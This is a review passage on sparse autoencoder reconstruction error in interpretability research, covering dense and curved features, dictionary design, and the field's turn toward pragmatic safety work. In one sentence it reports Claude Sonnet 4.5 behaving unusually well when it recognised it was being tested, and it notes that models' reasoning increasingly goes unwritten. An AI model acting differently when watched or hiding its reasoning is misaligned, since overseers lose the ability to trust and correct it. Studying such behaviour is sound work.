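Some error remains after each repair to the dictionary, its training or its scoring. The remaining error may arise because activations don't fit the linearity premise, which describes an activation as mostly a sparse sum of directions. Part of the activation may be dense, with a little information in each of thousands of directions. A feature may lie along a curve or a surface instead of a single direction. Or a network may store some features without using directions at all.

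### Variation spread over many directions

An SAE with only a few dozen active latents reconstructs a signal badly if it is spread evenly over thousands of directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a limit for this case. They write the activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning. The vector $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other, with an average squared length of 1. A TopK code keeps the $K$ largest coordinates. On average, the share of the spread-out variation that it captures is at most

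$$\frac{K}{m}\,\big(2\ln(2m) + 2\big).$$

The proof first shows that the largest of the $m$ squared coordinates is, on average, at most $b^2/m$ times the bracketed expression. The squares of the $K$ coordinates that the code keeps can't add up to more than $K$ times the largest square. Since the logarithm grows much more slowly than $m$, the captured share goes to zero as $m$ grows with $K$ fixed.

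The bound is loose, but one can calculate the share directly for 60 active latents:

| Directions the variation covers | Share captured |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96% |
| 300 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 3,584 | 13% |

The cue has only one coordinate, so the code keeps it whenever that coordinate is among the $K$ largest. The dictionary would therefore represent the cue and leave most of the richer variation in the error. Ma and colleagues tested whether latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text respond to such cues. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of these latents. Many supposed reasoning latents do respond to cues, as the theorem would suggest. But Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation, and their experiment doesn't measure whether the rest of the reasoning signal is dense.

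The theorem assumes perpendicular dictionary directions. A real dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, so it can contain closer matches, but Gao and colleagues' experiment with random vectors showed that the improvement is slow.

Dense variation could explain why the GPT-4 floor fell by only about a tenth when the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. For very dense variation, spread evenly over 3,584 perpendicular directions, the same change would reduce the uncaptured share from 92% to 78%, or by about 15%. Most of an SAE's latents would represent other features, so the actual reduction should be smaller, close to the one measured for GPT-4.

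### Latents that are active much of the time

Some SAE latents activate on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that this density comes from the model's activations rather than from a failure of training. Working on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions covered by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones.

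Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified what many of these latents track, including the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, the part of speech, and the first letter of the next word. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty, but much less when they froze the model's rescaling of activations.

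Other pairs seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and asked a second language model which side of the pair each continuation matched. The second model judged 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A direction like this could carry useful information without having a fixed meaning.

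Therefore, not everything a language model represents is sparse. But these dense signals lie along a small number of directions, so an SAE can keep a latent active for each direction and include the signals in its reconstruction. To cause a lasting error, dense signals would have to vary along hundreds or thousands of directions, and the existence of dense latents is not evidence that they do.

If activations have a dense part, the dictionary could represent it separately. Delisle and Tan's repair does this for a single direction, and in models other than Qwen it removed less than 5% of the remaining error. *Priors in Time* (2025) proposes a more general split, in which one component of each activation is predictable from earlier tokens and the other contains what is new. The method assumes the new component is independent from one token to the next but lets the full representation stay correlated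 over time. For example, it would no longer have to treat a paragraph's topic as a new sparse event at every word.

### Why a curved feature needs so many latents

In Mistral-7B, the activations for months form a ring in calendar order. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) moved activations around this ring, which changed the model's predictions of month names. The model therefore uses the ring, and no single direction describes it.

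As in the earlier example of a circle, an SAE can cover the ring with $N$ evenly spaced latents and use one at a time. If the ring has radius 1, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/N)$, or roughly $\pi/N$. Halving the error takes twice as many latents, and no finite number brings it to zero. If two latents can be active together, the SAE can reconstruct the ring perfectly with only four, which point right, left, up and down.

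Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Suppose a feature varies freely within some region of a $d$-dimensional space, at distance $t$ from the origin, and an SAE may use at most $k$ latents for it. If $k$ is less than $d$, keeping the error's length below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 5, so each halving of the error multiplies this minimum by 32. With two active latents it quadruples, and with three it doubles. With six, a dictionary of six latents reconstructs the feature exactly.

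The same effect appeared in SAEs trained on artificial activations. With 32 active latents instead of 64, the SAE used 647 latents for most of a 16-dimensional feature, up from about 32, and reconstruction was worse. For a four-dimensional feature, it used about 8 in both cases.

An L1 penalty encourages this splitting even when the SAE could use more active latents. Reconstructing a point halfway between two perpendicular latents takes a strength of 0.71 from each, and the penalty applies to the total of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at the point needs a strength of only 1, so adding it lowers the penalty even though the other two could already reconstruct the point. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof covers only the L1 penalty, so TopK training may not encourage splitting in the same way.

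### How curved features can use up a dictionary

An SAE that uses many latents for months has fewer left for rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a problem of dividing latents among features. (A manifold here is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) In the paper's model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. Each new latent goes to the feature where it reduces the total loss most.

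Extra latents can keep reducing the loss on a curved feature, whereas an ordinary one-directional feature gains nothing from a second latent. The number of features the SAE finds therefore depends on which falls faster, the loss on curved features (governed by $\beta$) or the frequency of new features (governed by $\alpha$). If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number grows in proportion to the SAE's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide finds only about 250 times as many features.

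A single curved feature can use up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed just one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the curved one.

In this situation the error contains ordinary rare features that the SAE could have learned, plus the remaining misfit on curved features. With the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the part from undiscovered features falls roughly as $N^{-0.4}$ and the misfit as $N^{-0.2}$, so the misfit eventually makes up most of the error. The model predicts that the error will keep falling toward zero, but slowly, and that dictionaries will be full of near-duplicates.

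Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of real features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points on a circle, the loss kept improving up to dozens of latents. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving early and didn't divide the circle into ever smaller pieces. A feature in a language model may well vary in strength as well as position, so it might take up few latents. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know the true frequencies or shapes of features.

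Actual SAEs do split curved concepts across multiple latents. Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents in a Mistral SAE that respond to names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the activity in that set. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs often combine latents that cover a whole curve with others that respond to short stretches of it. This splitting makes dictionaries harder to read, but 77 latents for the months is far fewer than if a single feature took up almost an entire dictionary.

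### Geometry and scaling at different layers

If curved features make an SAE's error fall more slowly with width, extra latents should reduce error least at the layers where activations have the most complicated shape. Zaher and colleagues tested this on the 844 Gemma Scope SAEs described earlier. For each layer, they estimated how fast the error falls with width at an L0 of 50. They then measured the shape of the activations on separate text, mainly by *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and *curvature*, how far a small neighbourhood of activations departs from a flat surface.

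The error fell more slowly at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the rate of decline, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. But many quantities change gradually with depth, and any of them might appear to explain the rate.

Zaher and colleagues therefore left out whole blocks of adjacent layers, along with their immediate neighbours, and predicted the rates there from the remaining layers. Flexible curves based only on depth fitted the known layers well but predicted the omitted ones badly. A model using intrinsic dimension and curvature explained 83% of the variation in the omitted layers of one Gemma model and 96% in the other. Each geometric measure alone also predicted them better than every depth-only curve. This is good evidence that the shape of a layer's activations helps predict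 how well an SAE will scale there.

It is weaker evidence that curvature causes the slow scaling. The geometric measures rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues can't separate their effects in Gemma. Most layers also had autoencoders of only two widths, so they had to estimate the scaling rates from a formula without an error floor. They think curvature predicts these rates mainly because a high floor makes the error appear to fall slowly.

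Ordinary sparse features might also register as curvature. Suppose a model has two features at right angles and only one is active at a time. The activations then form an L, and no straight line fits the points near the corner. A measure of departure from flatness would be high there, even though the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. Real activations combine thousands of features that switch on and off, so some of the measured curvature could come from corners like this.

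To separate the two measures, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions. The surfaces had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and varying amounts of curvature, and the SAEs had 256 to 4,096 latents with 32 active. Among surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, these were the shares of variation that each measure explained:

| | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
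|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Thirteen of the surfaces were completely flat, and the SAEs reconstructed those almost perfectly. This is expected, because a flat surface with at most 16 dimensions needs far fewer than 32 active latents. A curved surface with the same intrinsic dimension can bend through many more of the 128 dimensions, just as a coiled wire is intrinsically one-dimensional but takes up three dimensions.

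### Why curvature doesn't prove a floor

The error left at 4,096 latents is not a floor, and a rough calculation shows that curvature can affect it without creating one. Imagine that groups of latents each approximate a small, nearly flat piece of a surface. A piece of size $s$ departs from flatness by about $\kappa s^2/2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature, so its squared error is proportional to $\kappa^2 s^4$. Covering a surface of intrinsic dimension $d$ takes a number of pieces $n$ proportional to $s^{-d}$. Substituting for $s$ gives

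$$\text{error} \;\propto\; \kappa^2\, n^{-4/d}.$$

In this formula, intrinsic dimension sets how fast the error falls, and curvature multiplies the error at every width. Both effects match the results on artificial surfaces, but the formula's error goes to zero as $n$ grows, although the decline can be very slow. With 16 intrinsic dimensions, increasing the number of pieces from 256 to 4,096 only halves the error.

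Allowing more active latents is another way to avoid reconstruction error. By Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem, a feature that lies within a $d$-dimensional space needs only $d$ latents for an exact reconstruction, however curved it is. An activation with 30 active features, each spanning three dimensions, would need 90 latents. An SAE would have to approximate the features with finer and finer pieces if it were limited to 60 active latents, but not if it were limited to 100.

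A true floor therefore needs another cause, such as noise, an encoder that can't choose between neighbouring pieces, or training that doesn't use the extra latents. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at three layers in each model, and in both models the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. But three layers fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

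### Features that are not directions

Dense and curved features still occupy identifiable directions, or groups of directions, and add together. Csordás and colleagues (2024) reported an exception in small recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. When trained to repeat a sequence of tokens, the smallest networks stored the tokens at different orders of magnitude instead of in different directions. The researchers called these "onion" representations because one has to peel off the largest layer to see the next. Larger networks learned linear representations for the same task.

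For example, a network could store the digits 4 and 7 along one direction as the single number 4.7. A later step can recover the 7 by subtracting the 4, but no linear read-out can separate the two digits. An SAE with one latent along this direction reconstructs 4.7 perfectly but identifies neither digit. Such a feature might therefore cause no reconstruction error and still make the dictionary misleading. If the SAE instead returned 4.5, the squared error would be only about 0.2% of the squared length, but the second digit would be wrong.

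In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) cite onion features in a broader argument that each SAE design can detect only concepts of a particular shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose strengths between 1 and 2 along some direction mean one thing, and strengths above 3 mean another. A latent that turns on at 1 also responds to everything above 3. TopK latents compete with each other, which allows more complicated boundaries, but TopK fixes the number of active latents, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

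In tests on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs failed to recover concepts whose shape or dimension didn't fit the SAE's design. Part of the reconstruction error may therefore depend on the SAE design as well as the language model. The choice of design is also a testable assumption, because a dictionary that fits the features better should be able to describe them with fewer resources.

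### Dictionaries built from groups of directions

Several dictionaries from 2026 replace single latents with groups that turn on and off together. A group can represent a ring or a surface because its latents vary freely while it is active. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi's version, SASA, has 4,096 groups of six latents and activates 20 groups per token, for a total of 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates. They compared it with ordinary SAEs of the same size.

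SASA grouped related concepts much better than ordinary SAEs did. For each family of concepts, such as weekdays, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the SASA group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected the family. They then tested whether the chosen group or latents also revealed which member was present, such as which weekday. SASA's accuracy was 86%, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral-7B, removing the directions of the group for months lowered the probability of month names from 86% to 41% on prompts that called for one.

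But SASA's reconstructions raised the loss about three to four times as much as those of ordinary SAEs. Its loss recovered was 98.7%, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for ordinary SAEs. If the error in ordinary SAEs came mainly from their inability to represent multi-dimensional features, one would have hoped that SASA would raise the loss less.

The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary SAE. It can activate any 120 of its 24,576 latents, and specifying which ones takes about 1,089 bits. SASA activates 20 of 4,096 groups, which takes about 179 bits to specify. SASA also has to use six coordinates for a feature that needs only one. SASA's worse reconstruction could mean that most features in GPT-2 are one-dimensional, or only that the ordinary SAE has more freedom.

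Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, address this by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the choice of active groups, the coordinates within them, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They tested vision models, mainly DINOv3, and set the accuracy by degrading DINOv3's activations until the model's performance suffered. Image classification barely changed until about 20% of the variance was removed, while depth estimation fell to 95% of its original accuracy with about 10% removed.

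At the 20% level, groups gave shorter descriptions than single latents at every width and sparsity tested, and groups of two to four dimensions were best. Groups allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. On artificial sums of curves and surfaces, single groups recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each true component, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%.

This is stronger evidence for multi-dimensional features than a low reconstruction error, because the count rises with every extra coordinate. However, images contain continuous quantities such as position, orientation and lighting, so features in vision models may have more dimensions than those in language models. SASA is the more relevant test for language models, and its case for groups is based on how well they organise concepts rather than how much error they remove.

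### Whether the linear representation hypothesis survives

Researchers who describe much the same curved features disagree about what to call them. Dalili and Mahdavi present them as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis, and Michaud and colleagues assume a "multi-dimensional" version of it. Bhalla and colleagues place them outside the hypothesis, although their own model contains it as a special case. They write an activation as

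$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of active features and $m_i$ is a point on the curve or surface belonging to feature $i$. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary hypothesis.

The model still treats activations as sparse sums of features, but it no longer requires every feature to be one-dimensional, a claim Olah thought researchers could do without. It may also drop part of the claim he wanted to keep, because he expected features to grow stronger by scaling, and doubling a point on a ring of radius 1 moves it off the ring. If the ring's radius can vary, scaling is still possible, and Michaud and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs would then waste fewer latents on the ring. Curved features therefore look like an amendment to the hypothesis, though the role of scaling remains unsettled.

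The amendment needs limits, or it would fit any set of activations. A single surface containing every activation satisfies the equation above, with one active feature per token. Bhalla and colleagues rule this out by requiring each surface to have few dimensions and each activation to combine few surfaces. A dense component needs a similar restriction. Otherwise, one could define it as whatever the sparse part fails to reconstruct, and it would explain no more than an error node does. *Priors in Time* restricts its predictable component by requiring it to be computed from earlier tokens.

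The hypothesis can't be extended in this way to cover onion features. When two tokens are stored at different magnitudes along one direction, there are no separate directions or surfaces to add together. If a language model relied on onion features, researchers would have to abandon the hypothesis for that part of its computation. But Csordás and colleagues found that only the smallest of their recurrent networks relied solely on onion features, which is a weak reason to expect them in a large transformer.

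## How researchers have treated the error, judged by Lakatos's standard

Researchers who propose better encoders, narrower training text or curved features treat the error as an anomaly, since they expect some version of sparse dictionary learning to account for it. Others include the error as an unlabelled term. Some have moved to different methods, mostly citing reasons other than the error.

### Repairing the method or living with the error

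Engels and colleagues belong to the first group. They worried that larger SAEs may never remove the error from parts of an activation that are hard for SAEs to learn. But they concluded that researchers could still make SAEs "better, not just bigger". They suggested trying penalties other than sparsity, and testing new designs on small SAEs first, because the errors of small SAEs predict those of large ones. They also suggested adding a "dense side channel", a small set of directions that the SAE could use on every token alongside its sparse latents. The set has to be small because an SAE with a full linear path from input to output could copy the activation.

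None of these suggestions gives up the linearity premise, and Engels and colleagues considered one of their results reassuring about it. They found that a linear function of an activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as it would if the activation were a sum of nearly perpendicular features with roughly fixed strengths. However, any vector with a large constant part would pass this test. If a coordinate varies between 9 and 11, a straight line predicts its square to within 1, whatever caused the variation.

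Researchers who draw circuits usually include the error as error nodes. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post defending SAEs, presents this as a useful way to check whether the dictionary has captured the features relevant to a behaviour. It has if the error node turns out not to matter for that behaviour, but not if the node matters a lot. This is a reasonable way to use an incomplete dictionary, but it gives no reason to expect the error to shrink.

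### Sharkey's argument that the field is in crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argued that mechanistic interpretability had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense, though he called his own argument "vague and handwavy". In his account, the field inherited most of its ideas from computational neuroscience and has gone through two "waves", or small paradigms. In the first, which began around 2012, researchers studied individual neurons until polysemantic neurons made that difficult. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition, and researchers soon adopted sparse dictionary learning as the remedy. When they found that SAEs shrink their latents, they quickly produced several fixes, as one would expect in a period of normal science.

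Sharkey listed the anomalies that he thought remained unsolved in June 2025:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- There is no general way to identify features with several dimensions, or to tell where one ends and the next begins.
- The theory doesn't explain why features have the geometric arrangements they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the latents in large ones can often be broken down further.
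- A latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and a general latent can fall silent when a more specific one takes over part of its job.
- It is unclear what it means for a feature to be spread over several layers or attention heads.
- Attempts to use latents for practical tasks have had mixed results.

Reconstruction error is not on the list. The closest item is that small dictionaries miss features, which is the most benign explanation of the error. Several of the other problems could remain even if the error were zero. For example, a dictionary that covers a ring with a hundred latents can reconstruct it almost perfectly while still splitting one feature into a hundred pieces. The crisis Sharkey describes is therefore mainly about whether latents are the right units, and only slightly about how much they leave out.

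He thought discontent had become widespread after Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks, which he called "the straw that broke the camel's back". But he wrote that a crisis doesn't require everyone to be unhappy, and that researchers could still make real progress within the second wave.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Those results came from a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Lewis Smith, a joint first author, had questioned the strong feature hypothesis the year before. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, they should already make some useful task easier. It chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get past a model's refusals.

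The standard tool for this is a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. The team compared it with probes that read only one or a few SAE latents. A linear probe can use every coordinate, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training data, which a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to do. The team therefore expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, even if they did worse on familiar ones.

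The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. The best single latent did worse, even after the team fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data. SAE probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to the new ones than the linear probe did. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would transfer better.

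It's unclear how much the reconstruction error contributed to this failure. A probe on the latents can't use information that the SAE left in its error, so it may have missed some of the information about harmful intent. Or the SAE may have kept that information but spread it over many latents. Training one linear probe on the full reconstruction and another on the error alone would help distinguish these possibilities. The team noted that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended.

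Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but did not think they justified a change of direction by themselves. Other groups had reported similar disappointments with probing, steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) and unlearning (trying to remove specific knowledge from a model). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had initially looked promising, such as spotting spurious correlations in a dataset, but they didn't rule out other uses for SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

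The Google DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. It had still found SAEs helpful for debugging its own dataset, where they revealed differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. It advised researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding what limits SAEs. It also observed that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones, the same difficulty astronomers had with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury.

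### What the negative results tested

Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputed what the experiment had shown, arguing that even if SAEs broke activations down into understandable latents with no error, probes that read a few of those latents might still generalise no better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts, which is a separate claim from whether activations can be broken down this way. Since a perfect SAE could fail this test, failing it is weak evidence against the premises of sparse dictionary learning.

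Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that he held his view because SAEs had failed at a number of practical tasks, their known flaws (including missing features) had accumulated, and their few successes seemed niche. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should be easier to find.

Marks distinguished between problems with SAEs and problems with interpretability in general. When a simple method such as searching the training data beats an SAE, interpretability as a whole may be less necessary than people thought. Poor reconstruction counts specifically against SAEs, but only for someone who had expected them to reconstruct well. Marks had not, and had regarded SAEs as a kind of sophisticated clustering, loosely tied to the model's own mechanisms. He thought many others had hoped for "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list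 all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. That plan requires a nearly complete dictionary, so the error is much more serious for them.

### What the companies have done since

In December 2025 the same team explained its wider change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, and now preferred to work on specific safety problems where it could measure success. One reason it gave was that dictionary learning has significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away". But according to a footnote, larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their error, so the error can't all be interference from superposition.

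The footnote supports repair more than abandonment. If larger dictionaries keep finding recognisable concepts in the error of smaller ones, then the premises of sparse dictionary learning predict some of that error. The complaint in the main text is that much error remains and little is known about what that amount means. Google DeepMind wrote that perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and that it had no way to infer from a lower error what an SAE could do. Looking back on 2024, the team regretted measuring its progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It now wanted to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by results on practical tasks.

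In the post's main example, Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving unusually well when it recognised that it was being tested. A direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better for this than SAEs did.

Google DeepMind nevertheless released its largest collection of SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs has a lower priority, and offers the collection as a tool for others. McDougall and colleagues describe it as a response to a "surge" of research that uses SAEs to study how models work. They also built several repairs into its training, including a penalty on latents that are active too often and a method that makes specific latents less likely to silence general ones.

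Anthropic has followed a similar path. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) still described its approach as finding features first and then the circuits that connect them. In May 2026 it published work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers amplify them, and in June it described a new kind of SAE that averages over whole turns of a conversation. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the growing share of these models' reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output. Pressures like these would compete with any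 long-term project, even if SAEs left no error.

Leo Gao, the first author of the scaling study that found the floor, has not accepted the pragmatic turn. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks and pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right. Because the dispute is about the goal, someone can agree with Gao without expecting SAEs to achieve it.

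### How the field took up SAEs and turned against them

Critics give a less favorable account of this history. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer, because the company had amplified one latent. The critics say that much of the field converged on SAEs within months, although SAEs had no record of beating simpler methods. Negative results from outside the SAE community did little to reduce the enthusiasm. When well-known insiders reported disappointing results of their own in 2025, opinion turned abruptly against SAEs, and some people gave up on much more than the evidence justified.

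Google DeepMind's account supports the first part of this story, since the team says it learned little in its first six months of SAE work about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. The last part fits Smith and colleagues less well, because they described changing their minds gradually, based on several groups' results, and said which uses of SAEs they still expected to be worthwhile. Either way, the story is about why researchers changed their minds, and a method's assumptions may be true even if a field adopted and abandoned it for poor reasons.

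The usual defence of SAEs is that they are good at discovery. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can build a dataset and train a probe, but an SAE can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind credits SAEs and related dictionaries with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, with extracting a hidden goal from a model, and with finding that models plan ahead. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* calls the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection, but admits that they did not help in the author's own research. The post suggests letting an SAE use earlier tokens when it chooses latents, or training that choice by reinforcement learning.

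Work on SAEs continues. The studies of scaling in Llama and Gemma, of massive activations, of optimal dictionaries and of grouped latents all date from 2026. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) applies SAEs outside language models, to vectors that represent places on the Earth. This activity shows that researchers find SAEs useful or interesting. By Lakatos's standard, the record of predictions matters more, because a programme can be active and still be degenerating.

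### Which changes predicted something new

A change to the protective belt is progressive if it predicts something beyond the error it was meant to explain, and at least some of those predictions come true. The main changes have mixed records:

| Change | New prediction | Result | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop penalising strong latents | Reconstructions will no longer be biased towards zero | Confirmed, but the fitted floors come from SAEs without this penalty | Progressive for shrinkage; doesn't explain the floor |
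| Use wider dictionaries and more data | Common concepts will get latents before rare ones; longer training will help the widest SAEs most | Both confirmed | Progressive |
| Choose active latents more carefully | The same dictionary will leave much less error | Error fell by 3–5% in Gemma; nonlinear error hardly changed | Mostly unsuccessful in large models |
| Train on narrower text | Error on that text will fall, mainly in its linear part | Both confirmed on medical text | Progressive, but only for narrow uses |
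| Remove a dominant direction | Error in the other directions will fall | It fell by 34% in one model and by less than 5% in the others | Progressive for one model |
| Train on the model's output | The same number of latents will preserve behaviour much better | Confirmed | Progressive for splice cost; says little about what the error contains |
| Allow curved and multi-dimensional features | A layer's geometry will predict how SAEs scale there; grouped latents will describe activations better | The first confirmed in Gemma; the second confirmed in vision models, with mixed results in GPT-2 | Promising |
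| Assume a dense part of the activation | A small dense channel will remove much of the floor | Only tried with a single direction, which removed little | Mostly accommodates known facts |
| Assume features that form over several layers | Restoring one finished feature will repair a circuit | It took about 25 latents, and other explanations fit equally well | Unconfirmed |

The prediction about common concepts deserves more credit than it usually gets. If the error contains features too rare to have their own latents, then more common concepts should get latents first as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues found this pattern for groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Nobody could have inferred it from the size of the error alone. But Engels and colleagues also cite a finding by Bussmann and colleagues that only some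 of the additional latents in a larger SAE are new features, while others are finer versions of features the smaller SAE already had. Counting new latents would therefore exaggerate how many missing features the larger SAE has recovered.

The table omits several impressive results because they follow from algebra. Once an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, Delisle and Tan's formula for the error outside it follows from the definition of FVU, so its accuracy does not confirm any theory of SAEs. The theorem that an SAE's encoder can't always find the best latents is also omitted, because only an experiment can show whether the latents it finds are much worse. The most extreme case is the error node, which would make a circuit add up exactly with any dictionary.

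Other results are fits made after the fact. Gao and colleagues added a floor to their scaling law because the law fitted badly without one, so the improved fit doesn't confirm that a floor exists. Predicting results for SAEs left out of the fit is a better test. Koriagin and colleagues predicted the error of their widest dictionary from the narrower ones, and Zaher and colleagues predicted scaling rates at layers they had set aside. Michaud and colleagues' theory of how curved features use up latents explains why dictionaries contain near-duplicates, but researchers already knew about those. The theory's new claims depend on the frequencies and shapes of real features, which nobody has measured.

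Zahar's amendment to Lakatos's standard favors the explanation that curved features make SAEs scale slowly. Under the amendment, a theory earns credit for explaining a known fact if it was not devised to explain that fact. Engels and colleagues reported circular features in Mistral and Llama in 2024 to challenge the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, not to explain slow scaling. If such features do turn out to slow scaling, the explanation would earn credit even though researchers already knew that scaling was slow.

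Researchers have had most of their success with linear error, the part that shrinks anyway. Wider dictionaries and narrower text both mainly reduce this part, where missing features should show up. The nonlinear error, which stays nearly constant with width at the middle layers of Gemma, has been much harder to explain. Curvature is the best candidate so far, but the evidence linking it to this nearly constant error comes from three layers in each of two models.

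### The case for treating the error as a refutation

Someone who thinks the error refutes the linearity premise has to defend four claims:

1. The floor is real.
2. It isn't noise.
3. The missing part matters to the model.
4. No auxiliary assumption explains it.

Fits to GPT-4, Gemma and Llama support a floor, since they all level off with about a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained. At most of the Gemma layers where researchers could test for a floor, a curve with one fits better than a curve without. The best objection is that a slowly falling power law looks almost the same as a floor over the SAE widths in those fits. Any fitted floor also applies only to a fixed number of active latents, and a Llama SAE with more active latents left slightly less variance unexplained than the fitted floor.

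The evidence that the error isn't just noise comes from splicing altered activations into the model. SAE reconstructions harmed GPT-2's performance more than random changes of the same size to its activations, and restoring the nonlinear error in Gemma improved the model's predictions. But an SAE that activates the wrong latents would produce both results, even if everything it failed to represent were noise.

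Splicing OpenAI's largest SAE into GPT-4 cancelled the benefit of about 90% of the model's pretraining compute. That loss doesn't by itself show that the missing part matters, because a reconstruction can harm a model without lacking any information if later layers have never received anything like it. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, retraining only an SAE's decoder removed most of the distortion.

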